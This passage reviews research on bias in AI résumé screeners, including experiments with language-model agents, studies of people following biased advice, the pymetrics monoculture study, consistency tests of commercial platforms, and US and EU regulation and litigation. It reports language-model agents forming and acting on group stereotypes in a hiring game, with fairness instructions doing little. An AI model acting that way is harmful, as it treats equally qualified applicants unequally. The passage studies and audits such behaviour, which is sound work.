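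In another version, the groups did differ. Each had a 90% chance of success in one job class and 75% to 85% in the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Doubling the rounds to 80 didn't help. Wu and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration, but the task is also very hard. Someone who used all 80 rounds to try each group five times in each class, then chose the group with the most successes, would be right only about 39% of the time. Employers also often have only a few past hires from which to judge a group.

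### Why rewarding diversity worked

Wu and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt. One told the model that it valued equality and fairness, another asked it to try to be fair, and another described the city as valuing diversity. These sometimes reduced sorting, but none did so nearly as well as a bonus for variety. If the model had already hired *n* people from a group for the same class of job, hiring another earned an extra

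bonus = 1 / (1 + *n*)

After three Tufa doctors, a fourth would earn an expected 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 points, while the first Aima doctor would earn 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. With this bonus, every model except Gemini sorted the groups less than random assignment would, and less than people did when offered the same bonus.

The bonus worked because it changed which choice earned the most points. It also set a specific, measurable goal. A request to be fair leaves the points unchanged and doesn't define a fair assignment, so hiring whichever group had done well could count as fair. The models may still have formed stereotypes under the bonus, but acting on them no longer earned the most points.

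This remedy, a bonus that depends on an applicant's ethnicity, would be hard to use in real hiring. It lowered the success rate when Wu and colleagues gave each group a genuine advantage in one class of job. It also makes ethnicity count in the decision, which is what a name-swap audit is designed to detect. A narrower lesson for employers is that telling an agent to be fair can have little effect if the agent is rewarded for something else.

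### From invented groups to real applicants

The result doesn't depend on the hiring story or the point system. The models also sorted groups when they had to resettle refugees in Canadian cities (an average index of 1.13) or assign conscripts to military branches (1.26), both without points. The result also persisted when Wu and colleagues gave the models a common agent framework, which alternates between reasoning and using a tool. With this framework, GPT-4o scored 1.11 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.42.

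A high success rate makes early favourites unusually hard to displace. When Wu and colleagues lowered the rate to 10% for everyone, the models explored more and sorted less. GPT-4o, the fairest model in that test, came close to random assignment. But when each job had GPT-4o's estimate of a realistic success rate, which ranged from 6% to 87%, its index rose to 0.82, or 0.60 with written reasoning.

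The lack of information about individuals is a more serious limitation. In the refugee version, adding each person's age and education reduced the index by 0.70 on average, and most models came close to random assignment, though the index for Gemini and Claude stayed around 0.7. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape, which matter less for resettlement, reduced the index by only 0.42. A résumé contains far more relevant detail than an age and a level of education, so real screeners would probably rely less on group membership than the game suggests.

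Real groups are also subject to existing stereotypes. Wu and colleagues repeated the game with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, using jobs stereotypically associated with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again sorted the applicants strongly, with indices of 1.21 to 1.52, but the pattern was much the same in every run. The models seemed to be applying associations they already had rather than forming new ones from feedback, so this version doesn't show how much feedback alone would affect real groups.

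The game also shows each outcome immediately, while an employer may need months to learn whether someone is good at the job. A screener that reads every application in a fresh prompt has no memory of earlier ones, so it can't build up a preference from them. An agent is more likely to do so if it keeps notes on past hires or learns from a faster signal, such as whether recruiters accept its recommendations.

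An ordinary name-swap audit could miss bias that such an agent develops from its hiring history. An audit before deployment would come too early, because the agent would have no history yet. Averaging over many fresh simulations could also hide the bias, because when the groups are invented, a different one may end up at a disadvantage each time. To detect the bias, an auditor would have to swap the names while keeping the memory that the employer's agent has built up.

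## Experiments with people who receive the model's advice

Most of the experiments so far examine only the model's output, but employers usually leave the final decision to a person. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of hiring systems, and the University of Washington cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they never reject applicants without human review. Human review protects applicants from a biased screener only if the reviewer can recognise a bad recommendation and overrule it.

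### An experiment with biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran such an experiment with 528 online participants in the United States and 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, according to ratings from a separate group of people. Two were White men, and the other two men were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. Names and memberships in student and ethnic associations signalled race. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, which helped disguise the study's purpose and identify participants who weren't paying attention.

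An attentive participant therefore chose three of the four good candidates, and either the White or the non-White pair had to be in the majority. The first round came without advice. The other three, in random order, included recommendations that the researchers had scripted to look like a model's:

- Neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White candidate.
- Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one side and neither from the other.
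- Moderately biased advice favoured White candidates about as often as the three embedding models from Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 audit did, or favoured non-White candidates equally often.

The table shows how often the advice and the participants favoured White candidates.

| Advice | Advice, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | Advice, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
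| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, towards White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, towards non-White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, towards White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe, towards non-White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant preference. With moderately biased advice, they favoured White candidates about as often as the advice did. With severely biased advice, they resisted a little, but they still chose the recommended side in 85% to 91% of their selections.

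The 90.4% is the share of selections in which most of the chosen candidates were White, not the share of chosen candidates who were White. It means participants chose each White candidate about 95% of the time and each non-White candidate about 55% of the time, a callback gap of 40 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio is about 58%, well below the 80% warning level. Without advice, White and non-White candidates each had about a 75% chance of being chosen.

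In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) conclude that people can't adequately recognise and correct bias in a model's advice, and that the advice threatens their ability to decide for themselves. The experiment supports a narrower claim. Because the four candidates were equally good, it doesn't show whether people would accept a clearly weaker candidate on a model's advice, and someone with no preference could reasonably use the advice to break the tie. Participants also saw only three rounds of advice, too few to notice a moderate bias.

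Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant were still sometimes influenced by them. They changed their choices by only 4 percentage points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, with White candidates recommended for high-status jobs and non-White candidates for low-status ones. When the bias was reversed, they changed their choices by 49 points. They may have recognised only the familiar kind of bias. This analysis was exploratory, so its result is better treated as a hypothesis.

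### Did a bias test beforehand help?

Half of the participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the others took it afterwards. This test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, White faces and high status share a response key. Employers often use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

The University of Washington reports that bias dropped 13% among those who took the test first, but the evidence for this is weak. Taking the test first did have a statistically significant overall effect on how participants' preferences differed between high-status and low-status jobs. However, the 13% comes from comparisons between particular groups, none of which was significant. The apparent change was a better chance at high-status jobs for Black and Hispanic candidates and a worse chance at low-status jobs for Asian candidates, which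 fits the stereotype of Asian candidates less but hardly helps them.

These changes also concern people's choices in general. Wilson and colleagues report no significant effect of the test on how closely people followed the model's advice, so an employer shouldn't rely on the test to make reviewers more independent of a screener.

### From online participants to professional recruiters

Random assignment makes this good evidence that advice can change people's choices under time pressure, but it is weaker evidence of how much advice would change professionals' choices. A recruiter may know the job well, use the same tool for months and have to defend a poor choice to a manager. Participants had no such stake in the result. In 15% of the original rounds they chose the unqualified candidate, whom the advice never recommended, and the researchers excluded those rounds. Participants' hiring experience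 did not help predict their choices, but most were not professional recruiters.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half in human resources and half in banking. Those in human resources chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants had earlier done sums for five minutes, and the professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had solved more. Some professionals had no advice, while others saw grades from a conventional prediction program, not a language model. One version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" version ignored both traits. The researchers told the professionals which version they had, and warned those with the biased version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

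The professionals followed both versions equally often, but neither very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Yet the professionals, who favoured women without advice, favoured men when they received the biased version's advice. The fair version removed the gender preference but not the preference for Germans.

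The professionals followed the advice far less closely than the online participants did. Expertise may explain part of this, but the tasks also differed. The professionals compared applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and had just stated which of these traits they valued, so they had more reasons to disagree with the advice. In both experiments, however, biased advice shifted decisions in the direction of its bias, so distrusting a tool reduces its influence but does not prevent this shift.

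### What recruiters say about control

The model's advice is easy to identify in an experiment, but in a recruiter's daily work a model may also write the criteria and prepare the information that the recruiter uses. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people who recruit in the United States and use generative AI. Most insisted that they made the decisions themselves. One called herself "the deciding factor", and another said his team didn't use AI for any real hiring decisions.

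Their descriptions of the work were less clear-cut. Models had often shaped the choice at several earlier stages:

- **Defining the job:** models turned conversations with hiring managers into job descriptions, profiles of the ideal candidate, interview questions and scoring rubrics.
- **Filtering:** one recruiter said she didn't necessarily have to double-check whom her tool had filtered out. Another moved the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved to interviews "almost blindly", but still felt in control because the agent followed her instructions.
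- **Summarising:** models condensed interviews for hiring managers. Full transcripts existed, but one recruiter said that people very rarely read them.

A rubric can affect every applicant without anyone noticing. One director described a team that used a model-written rubric without checking it properly. The team noticed that the seventh item didn't belong only when they had to score candidates on it, because nobody had asked the candidates about it.

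Some recruiters also distrusted résumés that matched the job too perfectly, suspecting that AI had written them, and relied more on instinct and cultural fit. Such judgments are independent of the model, but they may bring back the biases that structured screening was supposed to reduce. One recruiter acknowledged that her own bias was part of all her hiring.

The interviews show that a person can sincerely claim to have made the decision when a model chose the criteria, the candidates and the evidence. With 22 volunteers, they can't show how common these habits are or whether the habits changed who was hired.

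### Effects on who applies

Some people don't apply because they don't want a model to judge them. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, studied this with 1,191 people in the United Kingdom. Participants did sums and wrote a short application about their motivation, strategy and performance. They then decided whether to apply under each of four arrangements. Applying paid £16 if their application ranked first among four and nothing otherwise, while staying out paid a guaranteed £4. For someone indifferent to risk, applying was therefore worthwhile if the chance of winning was above 25%.

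Human employers and GPT-4o scored the applications. In the two mixed arrangements, one of them made the decision after seeing the other's score.

| Who evaluated the application | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|
| Person only | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Person, advised by GPT-4o | 32.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o, advised by a person | 31.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o only | 30.0% | 28.8% |

Applications fell by 3.2 points among men and 4.6 among women when GPT-4o alone, rather than a person, evaluated applicants. Both declines are statistically significant, but the difference between them could be due to chance. Women's share of applicants would fall only from about 49.7% to 48.6%.

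Most of the decline came from people who had avoided competition earlier in the experiment, choosing a fixed payment per correct sum over a winner-takes-all prize. Among them, 23.4% of women applied when a person evaluated them and 19.2% when GPT-4o did. For men, the figures were 20.3% and 15.8%. Giving a person the final say restored the men's rate almost completely, but the women's rate rose only to 20.0%. Human review can therefore come too late for people already discouraged by a model's involvement.

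GPT-4o gave the women who avoided competition an average score of 6.2 out of 10, compared with 4.7 to 4.9 for the two groups of men, so these women were not weak applicants. They had expected a lower score, 5.9. Irlenbusch and colleagues report that the difference from men is only marginally significant, which is surprising for such a large gap in groups of this size, so the result needs checking.

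Telling participants whether evaluators would see their gender had no detectable effect, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out changes of several points. Real employers may also see different effects. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite field experiments by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci in which AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants for technology jobs, largely because women expected it to be less prejudiced. An employer can't assume that a screener will discourage women, but should compare who applies before and after introducing one, because an audit of the applications received can't detect people who chose not to apply.

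### What a reviewer of the shortlist can correct

A reviewer who sees only the shortlist can reject applicants the model wrongly advanced, such as Webster's invented applicant with the irrelevant financial jargon, but can't reconsider those it wrongly rejected.

In an invented example, 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B are equally qualified. The model shortlists 15 from group A and 5 from group B. A perfectly fair reviewer then picks one in five from each group, which gives 3 people from group A and 1 from group B. The adverse impact ratios of the two stages multiply:

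overall ratio = screening ratio × review ratio = (5 / 15) × 1 = 33%

Although the review is fair, the outcome is as unequal as the shortlist. To end with two people from each group, the reviewer would have to choose 2 of the 15 shortlisted people from group A and 2 of the 5 from group B, which would mean treating equally qualified people differently. Reviewing the rejected applications is a better way to correct the error.

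Records from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, suggest that looking beyond a model's list of candidates can matter. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs for which professional recruiters could consult the model's list, search the CV database themselves, or do both. The model was trained to score how well a CV matches a job and was not a chatbot. Recruiters did not see names, photos or gender in the search results.

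The measure is a woman's chance of selection divided by a man's, among everyone with an active CV. In the 37,070 jobs where recruiters consulted the list, this ratio was 0.71 for the model's top candidates, 0.79 for those recruiters contacted from the list, and 0.88 for those they found afterwards by searching. All three figures cover the same jobs, so the mix of jobs can't explain the increase.

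Another possible explanation is that the list already contained many of the best-matching men, leaving relatively more women to find. The comparison also includes people unqualified for a given job, so a ratio of 1 isn't necessarily the right target. Kaya works for Jobindex. Still, recruiters who could choose only from the list could not have made the later, more balanced selections.

A reviewer needs evidence from outside the screener's shortlist to disagree with it. The most useful evidence is a random sample of rejected applications, mixed with shortlisted ones and shown without the model's scores. If 5% of rejected applicants deserved an interview, a sample of 20 rejected applications would include at least one of them 64% of the time, and a sample of 60 would do so 95% of the time. Totals by group across many vacancies can also reveal a pattern that no single shortlist shows.

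For individual cases, the reviewer needs the original application and the criteria, not just the model's summary. The model's stated reasons are not enough, since they can leave out the influence of a name. It also helps to know whether running the model again on the same application changes the result. Surati and colleagues suggest having recruiters write down their own reasons before they see the model's output, so that they have an independent judgment to compare with it.

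The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues asked for guidance on when to overrule a tool and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They also said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Guidance and feedback will therefore change little unless the employer wants reviewers to act on them.

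## Evidence from screening tools in use

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers chose the model, the prompt and the applicants. A screener in everyday use adds a vendor's prompt, the employer's settings and a pass mark, and the vendor may replace the model every few months. There is very little public evidence on how such systems treat real applicants, and the largest study concerns software that doesn't read résumés.

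Outsiders rarely have enough data to assess screening tools in use. A study inside one company can't show what happens when an applicant applies to another. An experiment that sends employers invented applications, like the one by Kline and colleagues, records each employer's reply but not how any screening software affected it. Vendors have the missing data but little reason to share it. In a lawsuit against the software company Workday, a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, according to the list of rulings in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

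Regulators sometimes learn more about screening tools in use. The *AI in recruitment outcomes report* from the ICO, the UK's data protection authority, warns that recruiters may act on scores with limited scientific validity. Otherwise, the public has to rely on court filings, tests by campaigners, vendors' own studies and the records that vendors occasionally open.

### Four million applications through one vendor

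*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applications passed through one vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research.

These screeners scored applicants on online games rather than résumés, and they were not language models. Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as processing speed, trust, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 got a "recommend", and the others a "do not recommend".

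The models recommended 58.2% of applicants on average. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejected, because a position drew about 2,400 applications and nobody could read them all. The researchers did not see the employers' final decisions.

The study therefore can't show how a language model reacts to a name or a hobby. It is still useful here because its two main findings address questions that also arise with language models, namely how to measure a screener's effects and what happens when many employers share one.

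### Why pooled figures missed the adverse impact

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier compared selection rates by race across all applications and found no gap large enough to be a warning sign under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. They then tested each position separately, because the guidelines are meant to apply to one job at a time. The last column shows the share of positions where the group's disadvantage was large enough to count as adverse impact.

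| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Rate divided by White applicants' rate | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 97% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 91% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 90% | 10.6% |

A position counted only if the group's adverse impact ratio was below 80% and chance was an unlikely explanation. For the second condition, the researchers calculated

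*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the selection rates of the group and of the most-selected group, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The difference is significant if *z* is at least 1.96 in either direction. Suppose a position recommends 15 of 30 Black applicants and 20 of 30 White ones. The ratio is 75%, but *z* is only about 1.3 in size, so the position would not count. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, *z* would be about 4.1, and it would.

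Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, so Bommasani and colleagues also corrected for the number of tests. Without this correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6% of positions instead of 10.6%.

An invented example shows how pooling can hide a disadvantage. One vendor screens for a warehouse job and a finance job:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate divided by White rate |
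|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 100% |
| Finance | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 50% |
| Both together | 180 of 300 (60%) | 160 of 300 (53%) | 113% |

The finance screener recommends Black applicants half as often as White ones, yet the pooled figures make Black applicants look favoured. This can happen even if the warehouse screener doesn't favour them, because it recommends most people and a larger share of Black applicants than of White ones apply there.

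Grouping similar jobs also hid adverse impact. When Bommasani and colleagues combined positions by broad occupation, only architecture and engineering still had ratios below 80%, for Black and Asian applicants, even though several other occupations contained positions with adverse impact.

About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against them, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, mistakenly gives 26% as the share of applicants. If Black and Asian applicants to the positions with adverse impact had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced.

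The summary also says that these tools "increase racial bias", which goes beyond the evidence. The study doesn't compare the tools with how the same employers would have chosen without them. It compares only selection rates, which can't separate the models' effect from differences among the applicants. Only 40% of applicants stated their race. Many lived outside the United States, with London the most common city, so US law may not cover some of the positions.

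### Rejected everywhere by one system

When two companies use the same screening vendor, the second judgment of an applicant may largely repeat the first, though the applicant expects them to be separate. The vendor pymetrics kept game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application a person made to its clients for most of a year. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, which would give an applicant the same score at each.

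To see how often this shut people out, Bommasani and colleagues compared the share of applicants whom every position rejected with the share expected if the decisions were independent. If *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are the selection rates at *k* positions, the expected share is

(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ)

If rejections were independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would mean that about 3% of people who applied to four positions were rejected from all four. The actual figure was 10%. For people who applied to ten positions, the same rough calculation gives about 0.02%, but 4% were rejected from all ten. The study's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also lower than the observed share for every number of applications.

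Some applicants may be rejected everywhere because employers share a vendor, but applicants also differ in ability, and a weak one will fail often even if every employer decides independently. Suppose half of all applicants have a 64% chance of rejection at any employer and the other half have a 20% chance. The average is 42%, similar to the rate at pymetrics, but about 8.5% of applicants will be rejected by all four employers they apply to, even without shared software.

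Bommasani and colleagues try to answer this objection with data from Kline and colleagues' experiment, where rejections at different companies were roughly independent. But Kline and colleagues had invented those applicants and made them about equally appealing. Independent rejections would be expected in a sample with no strong or weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of information on applicants' quality affects this finding. The excess rejections are real, but it is not known how many of them the shared vendor caused.

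The researchers could also test what would have happened if the same people had applied everywhere, which no experiment on human recruiters could do. At their request, pymetrics ran 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, which gave usable results for 939. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. Because people don't apply for every job, the researchers also limited the draw to positions that shared applicants with the ones each person had actually applied for. An applicant then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

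Language models could spread this problem more widely because different vendors may rent the same model. Bommasani and colleagues warn that systems from different companies can reject the same people when they share a component such as a model. How often this happens depends partly on whether the model gives the same applicant the same score each time.

### The same CV, ten times

In early 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested this on two commercial platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and published the results in *Humanless Resources?* that July. When tested, Talenteria scored candidates with GPT-4-generation OpenAI models, so this is a rare outside test of a language-model screener that employers can buy.

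Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes a test in which two staff members applied for jobs using their real careers, one as a legal officer and the other as a technologist. The group created ten identical adverts for each job and sent the same CV to all ten. Talenteria scored the legal officer's CV between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving the technologist a 28% match eight times out of ten. Talenteria's scores also varied when the group sent the same CV to a single advert ten times.

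With a pass mark of 6, two of the legal officer's ten submissions would have failed and eight would have passed, so 16 of the 45 possible pairs would have received different decisions. If an auditor had put a different name on each version and run it once, those 16 would have looked like discordant pairs, although nothing in the CV had changed.

The filter also seems to have malfunctioned. When Privacy International set the pass mark in Talenteria, the software rejected two technologist applications with a score of 2.83 but not others with the same score. An audit of the model alone would have missed this fault, because it arose in the software that acts on the scores.

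The group then asked ChatGPT to write a CV for each job from the advert and a list of the applicant's previous jobs, and submitted the result unedited. The technologist's version had a placeholder instead of a degree and university, but Talenteria gave it 4.57 nine times and 4.4 once, at least 1.1 points more than any submission of the real CV. The ChatGPT versions also did better for the legal officer job and on Manatal.

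This doesn't show that the platforms prefer AI writing as such. The staff had written bare-bones CVs, while ChatGPT was given the advert and used its wording. Talenteria (2026) gives this explanation in its reply, saying that a closely tailored CV contains more matching terms. A fairer comparison would include a CV that a person had tailored to the advert. Even so, a screener that gives a higher score to a CV with the degree left blank has trouble recognising qualifications. Webster's applicant with the irrelevant financial jargon exposed a similar weakness.

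Some of the group's other criticisms are less convincing. Manatal raised the legal officer's match from 60% to 70% after the testers added a requirement for proficiency in at least one official UN language, even though the CV listed no languages. But English is an official UN language and the application was for a job in London, so the increase may have been reasonable.

The test covers two people's CVs in free trial accounts and doesn't examine race or gender. Manatal did not reply to the group. Talenteria has since moved to GPT-5 models. It now draws its criteria more closely from the job description and lets recruiters overrule the score. It releases a new version about once a month, so an audit can soon go out of date.

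### Evidence in favour of automated screening

Audit studies can't show whether a tool finds people who do well at the job. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a field experiment that came closer by following real hires. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with the recruiting firm PSG Global Solutions to randomly assign 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, one with a voice AI, or a choice between the two.

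Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be in it after 30 days. About half of PSG's recruiters had expected retention to be worse. Given the choice, 80% of applicants picked the AI. In a survey, applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination half as often.

If the figures for starting and staying both count everyone interviewed, people who started work stayed at about the same rate in both groups, and the gain came from more people starting. But the article also reports that starters who had the AI interview were 6% more likely to stay. That would leave about 25% more people at work after 30 days, not 17%, so the two claims are inconsistent.

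The experiment is strong evidence that automation can improve hiring, but the AI only asked the questions. Human recruiters then judged the answers along with a standardised test. Jabarian thinks that candidates gave clearer and more relevant answers to the AI, which gave the recruiters better information. A résumé screener instead judges information that applicants have already supplied. The survey on discrimination records what applicants felt, and they couldn't see how the recruiters treated anyone else.

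*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested résumé screening directly. It compared nine general-purpose language models with Match Score, a model trained on hiring data, on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. All of the researchers work for Eightfold, which sells Match Score.

The study measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen successful candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, where guessing would give 50%. Match Score reached 85%, and the best general models reached 77%. To assess fairness, the study counted everyone at or above a model's median score as selected and calculated adverse impact ratios. The lowest ratio for any racial group was 96% with Match Score and between 64% and 81% with the general models.

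Eightfold's interest in the result is a reason to examine the comparison closely. Candidates counted as successful if they reached an on-site interview or an offer, so the test measures agreement with recruiters rather than job performance. Match Score was trained on earlier hiring data, while the general models were given only a prompt. Match Score would have had a further advantage if recruiters could see it when they made their choices.

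The low ratios also need careful interpretation. GPT-4o's lowest, 77%, compares Native American candidates with Asian ones, and its margin of error is 7 points, so the true ratio could be above the 80% threshold. Its rates for Black and White candidates were much closer, at 65.9% and 68.5%. The software had removed names from the résumés, so these gaps can't be due to names, but they could come from proxy cues or from differences in the candidates' experience.

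Even so, general models did better than the researchers' conclusion suggests. Without any training on hiring records, they agreed with real recruiters far more often than chance. This is a useful positive control on real applicants, but it provides little evidence about whether the recruiters chose well.

### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

Name-swap audits test for unequal treatment, which in US discrimination law means deciding differently because of someone's race, sex or another protected trait. Impact ratios compare selection rates to test for unequal effect, which lawyers call disparate impact. This means using a rule that looks neutral but excludes one group much more often. A screener can pass either test and fail the other, as the two invented schools' screeners did.

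A procedure with an unequal effect can still be legal. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) explain in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that if the ratio is below 80%, the employer must show that the procedure is job-related and necessary for the business. A court may also ask whether another method would serve the employer as well while excluding fewer people. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether pymetrics had such an alternative.

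The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rule on unequal effect, though applicants can still sue. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles job discrimination, to drop the rule from their enforcement work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that even before that order, the EEOC had brought no case of its own over an employer's use of AI.

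Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The law puts no duties on vendors, which can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

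Sharma and Molamohammadi cite one study in which only 5% of employers had posted an audit report. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. An analysis of 116 filed audits found missing demographic data and unclear methods. Some audits reported the make-up of the group that advanced but not how the tool had filtered qualified candidates. If 60% of those who advanced are White, for instance, the result could be fair or very unfair, depending on who applied.

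The city's guidance also lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and its worked example appears to pool all of that data. Bommasani and colleagues point out that pooling can hide adverse impact at individual positions, as it did at pymetrics. Because the audits compare selection rates, a tool can pass without anyone checking whether its result changes when the name on a résumé is swapped or the same résumé is submitted twice.

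The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, but sets no fixed ratio to meet. Vendors will have to use representative data, document their systems and manage risks, while employers will have to provide human oversight, monitor results and tell applicants about the screening.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published amendments to the Act on 24 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk systems of this kind.

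### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched US case began with Derek Mobley, who says that companies using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 positions. He and three other plaintiffs allege discrimination on grounds including race, age, sex and disability. Workday denies this and says its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics" (HR Dive, 2026). If true, that would help Workday against a claim of unequal treatment, but a tool can affect groups unequally without identifying anyone's race or age.

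Workday supplies the software but its customers do the hiring, so the court first had to consider whether Workday could be liable at all. In an early ruling, the court found it plausible that employers had delegated the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, which would make Workday their agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that this finding depended heavily on how much the software decided by itself.

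Several rulings in 2026 also went mostly against Workday. In March, Judge Rita Lin held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring claims of unequal effect under the federal age discrimination law. In June, she allowed claims under California law because the plaintiffs say that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. In the same order, she let one plaintiff argue that the tools may treat signs of medical leave as a proxy for illness, but dismissed another's race claim because the plaintiff had added it without permission, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The latest ruling that Law360 lists, from early July, denied Workday an immediate appeal on the age question.

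None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate. Most of them answered motions to dismiss, which Bussing describes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* as "basically a legal 'So what?'" In ruling on such a motion, the court assumes that everything the plaintiffs say is true and decides whether they would then have a legal claim.

The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed those with age claims to join as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. She reasoned that common evidence could show whether Workday's system has an unequal effect on people over 40, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to reject nationwide classes for the other claims. The dispute covers three features, including one that compares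 résumés with job postings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that two different firms built these features, that the features were trained on different data, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them.

The pymetrics study found adverse impact at some positions and none at most others, which supports Workday's point that customers' results can differ. But it also shows that finding no adverse impact on average across all customers would not clear the company. Lin is due to hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

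## How to check value-laden judgments delegated to a model

A screener can pass one kind of test and fail another, so an employer needs several checks. The fast version of Grok, for example, gave every group the same average score for two jobs, but gave a fraud specialist's résumé 92 out of 100 for a human resources post. The same checks suit other work in which a general-purpose model ranks or selects people, such as awarding grants.

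| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down what may and may not affect the decision | Vague, irrelevant or unlawful criteria | Whether the model follows the criteria |
| 2. Run a positive control | A screener that ignores qualifications | Unequal treatment of equally qualified people |
| 3. Swap names and proxy cues | Decisions that depend on the tested cues | Cues nobody thought to test |
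| 4. Swap order and labels | Decisions that depend on a candidate's place in the list | A steady preference for something irrelevant |
| 5. Rerun unchanged applications | Decisions that depend on chance | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| 6. Vary the context, using the real prompt | Bias that appears only for some jobs or pass marks | Contexts outside the test |
| 7. Test the whole screening procedure | Faults in file reading, filters or human review | People who never apply, and later changes |
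| 8. Monitor outcomes by position | Gaps among real applicants, whatever the cue | The cause of a gap, and gaps in small groups |

### Criteria and positive controls

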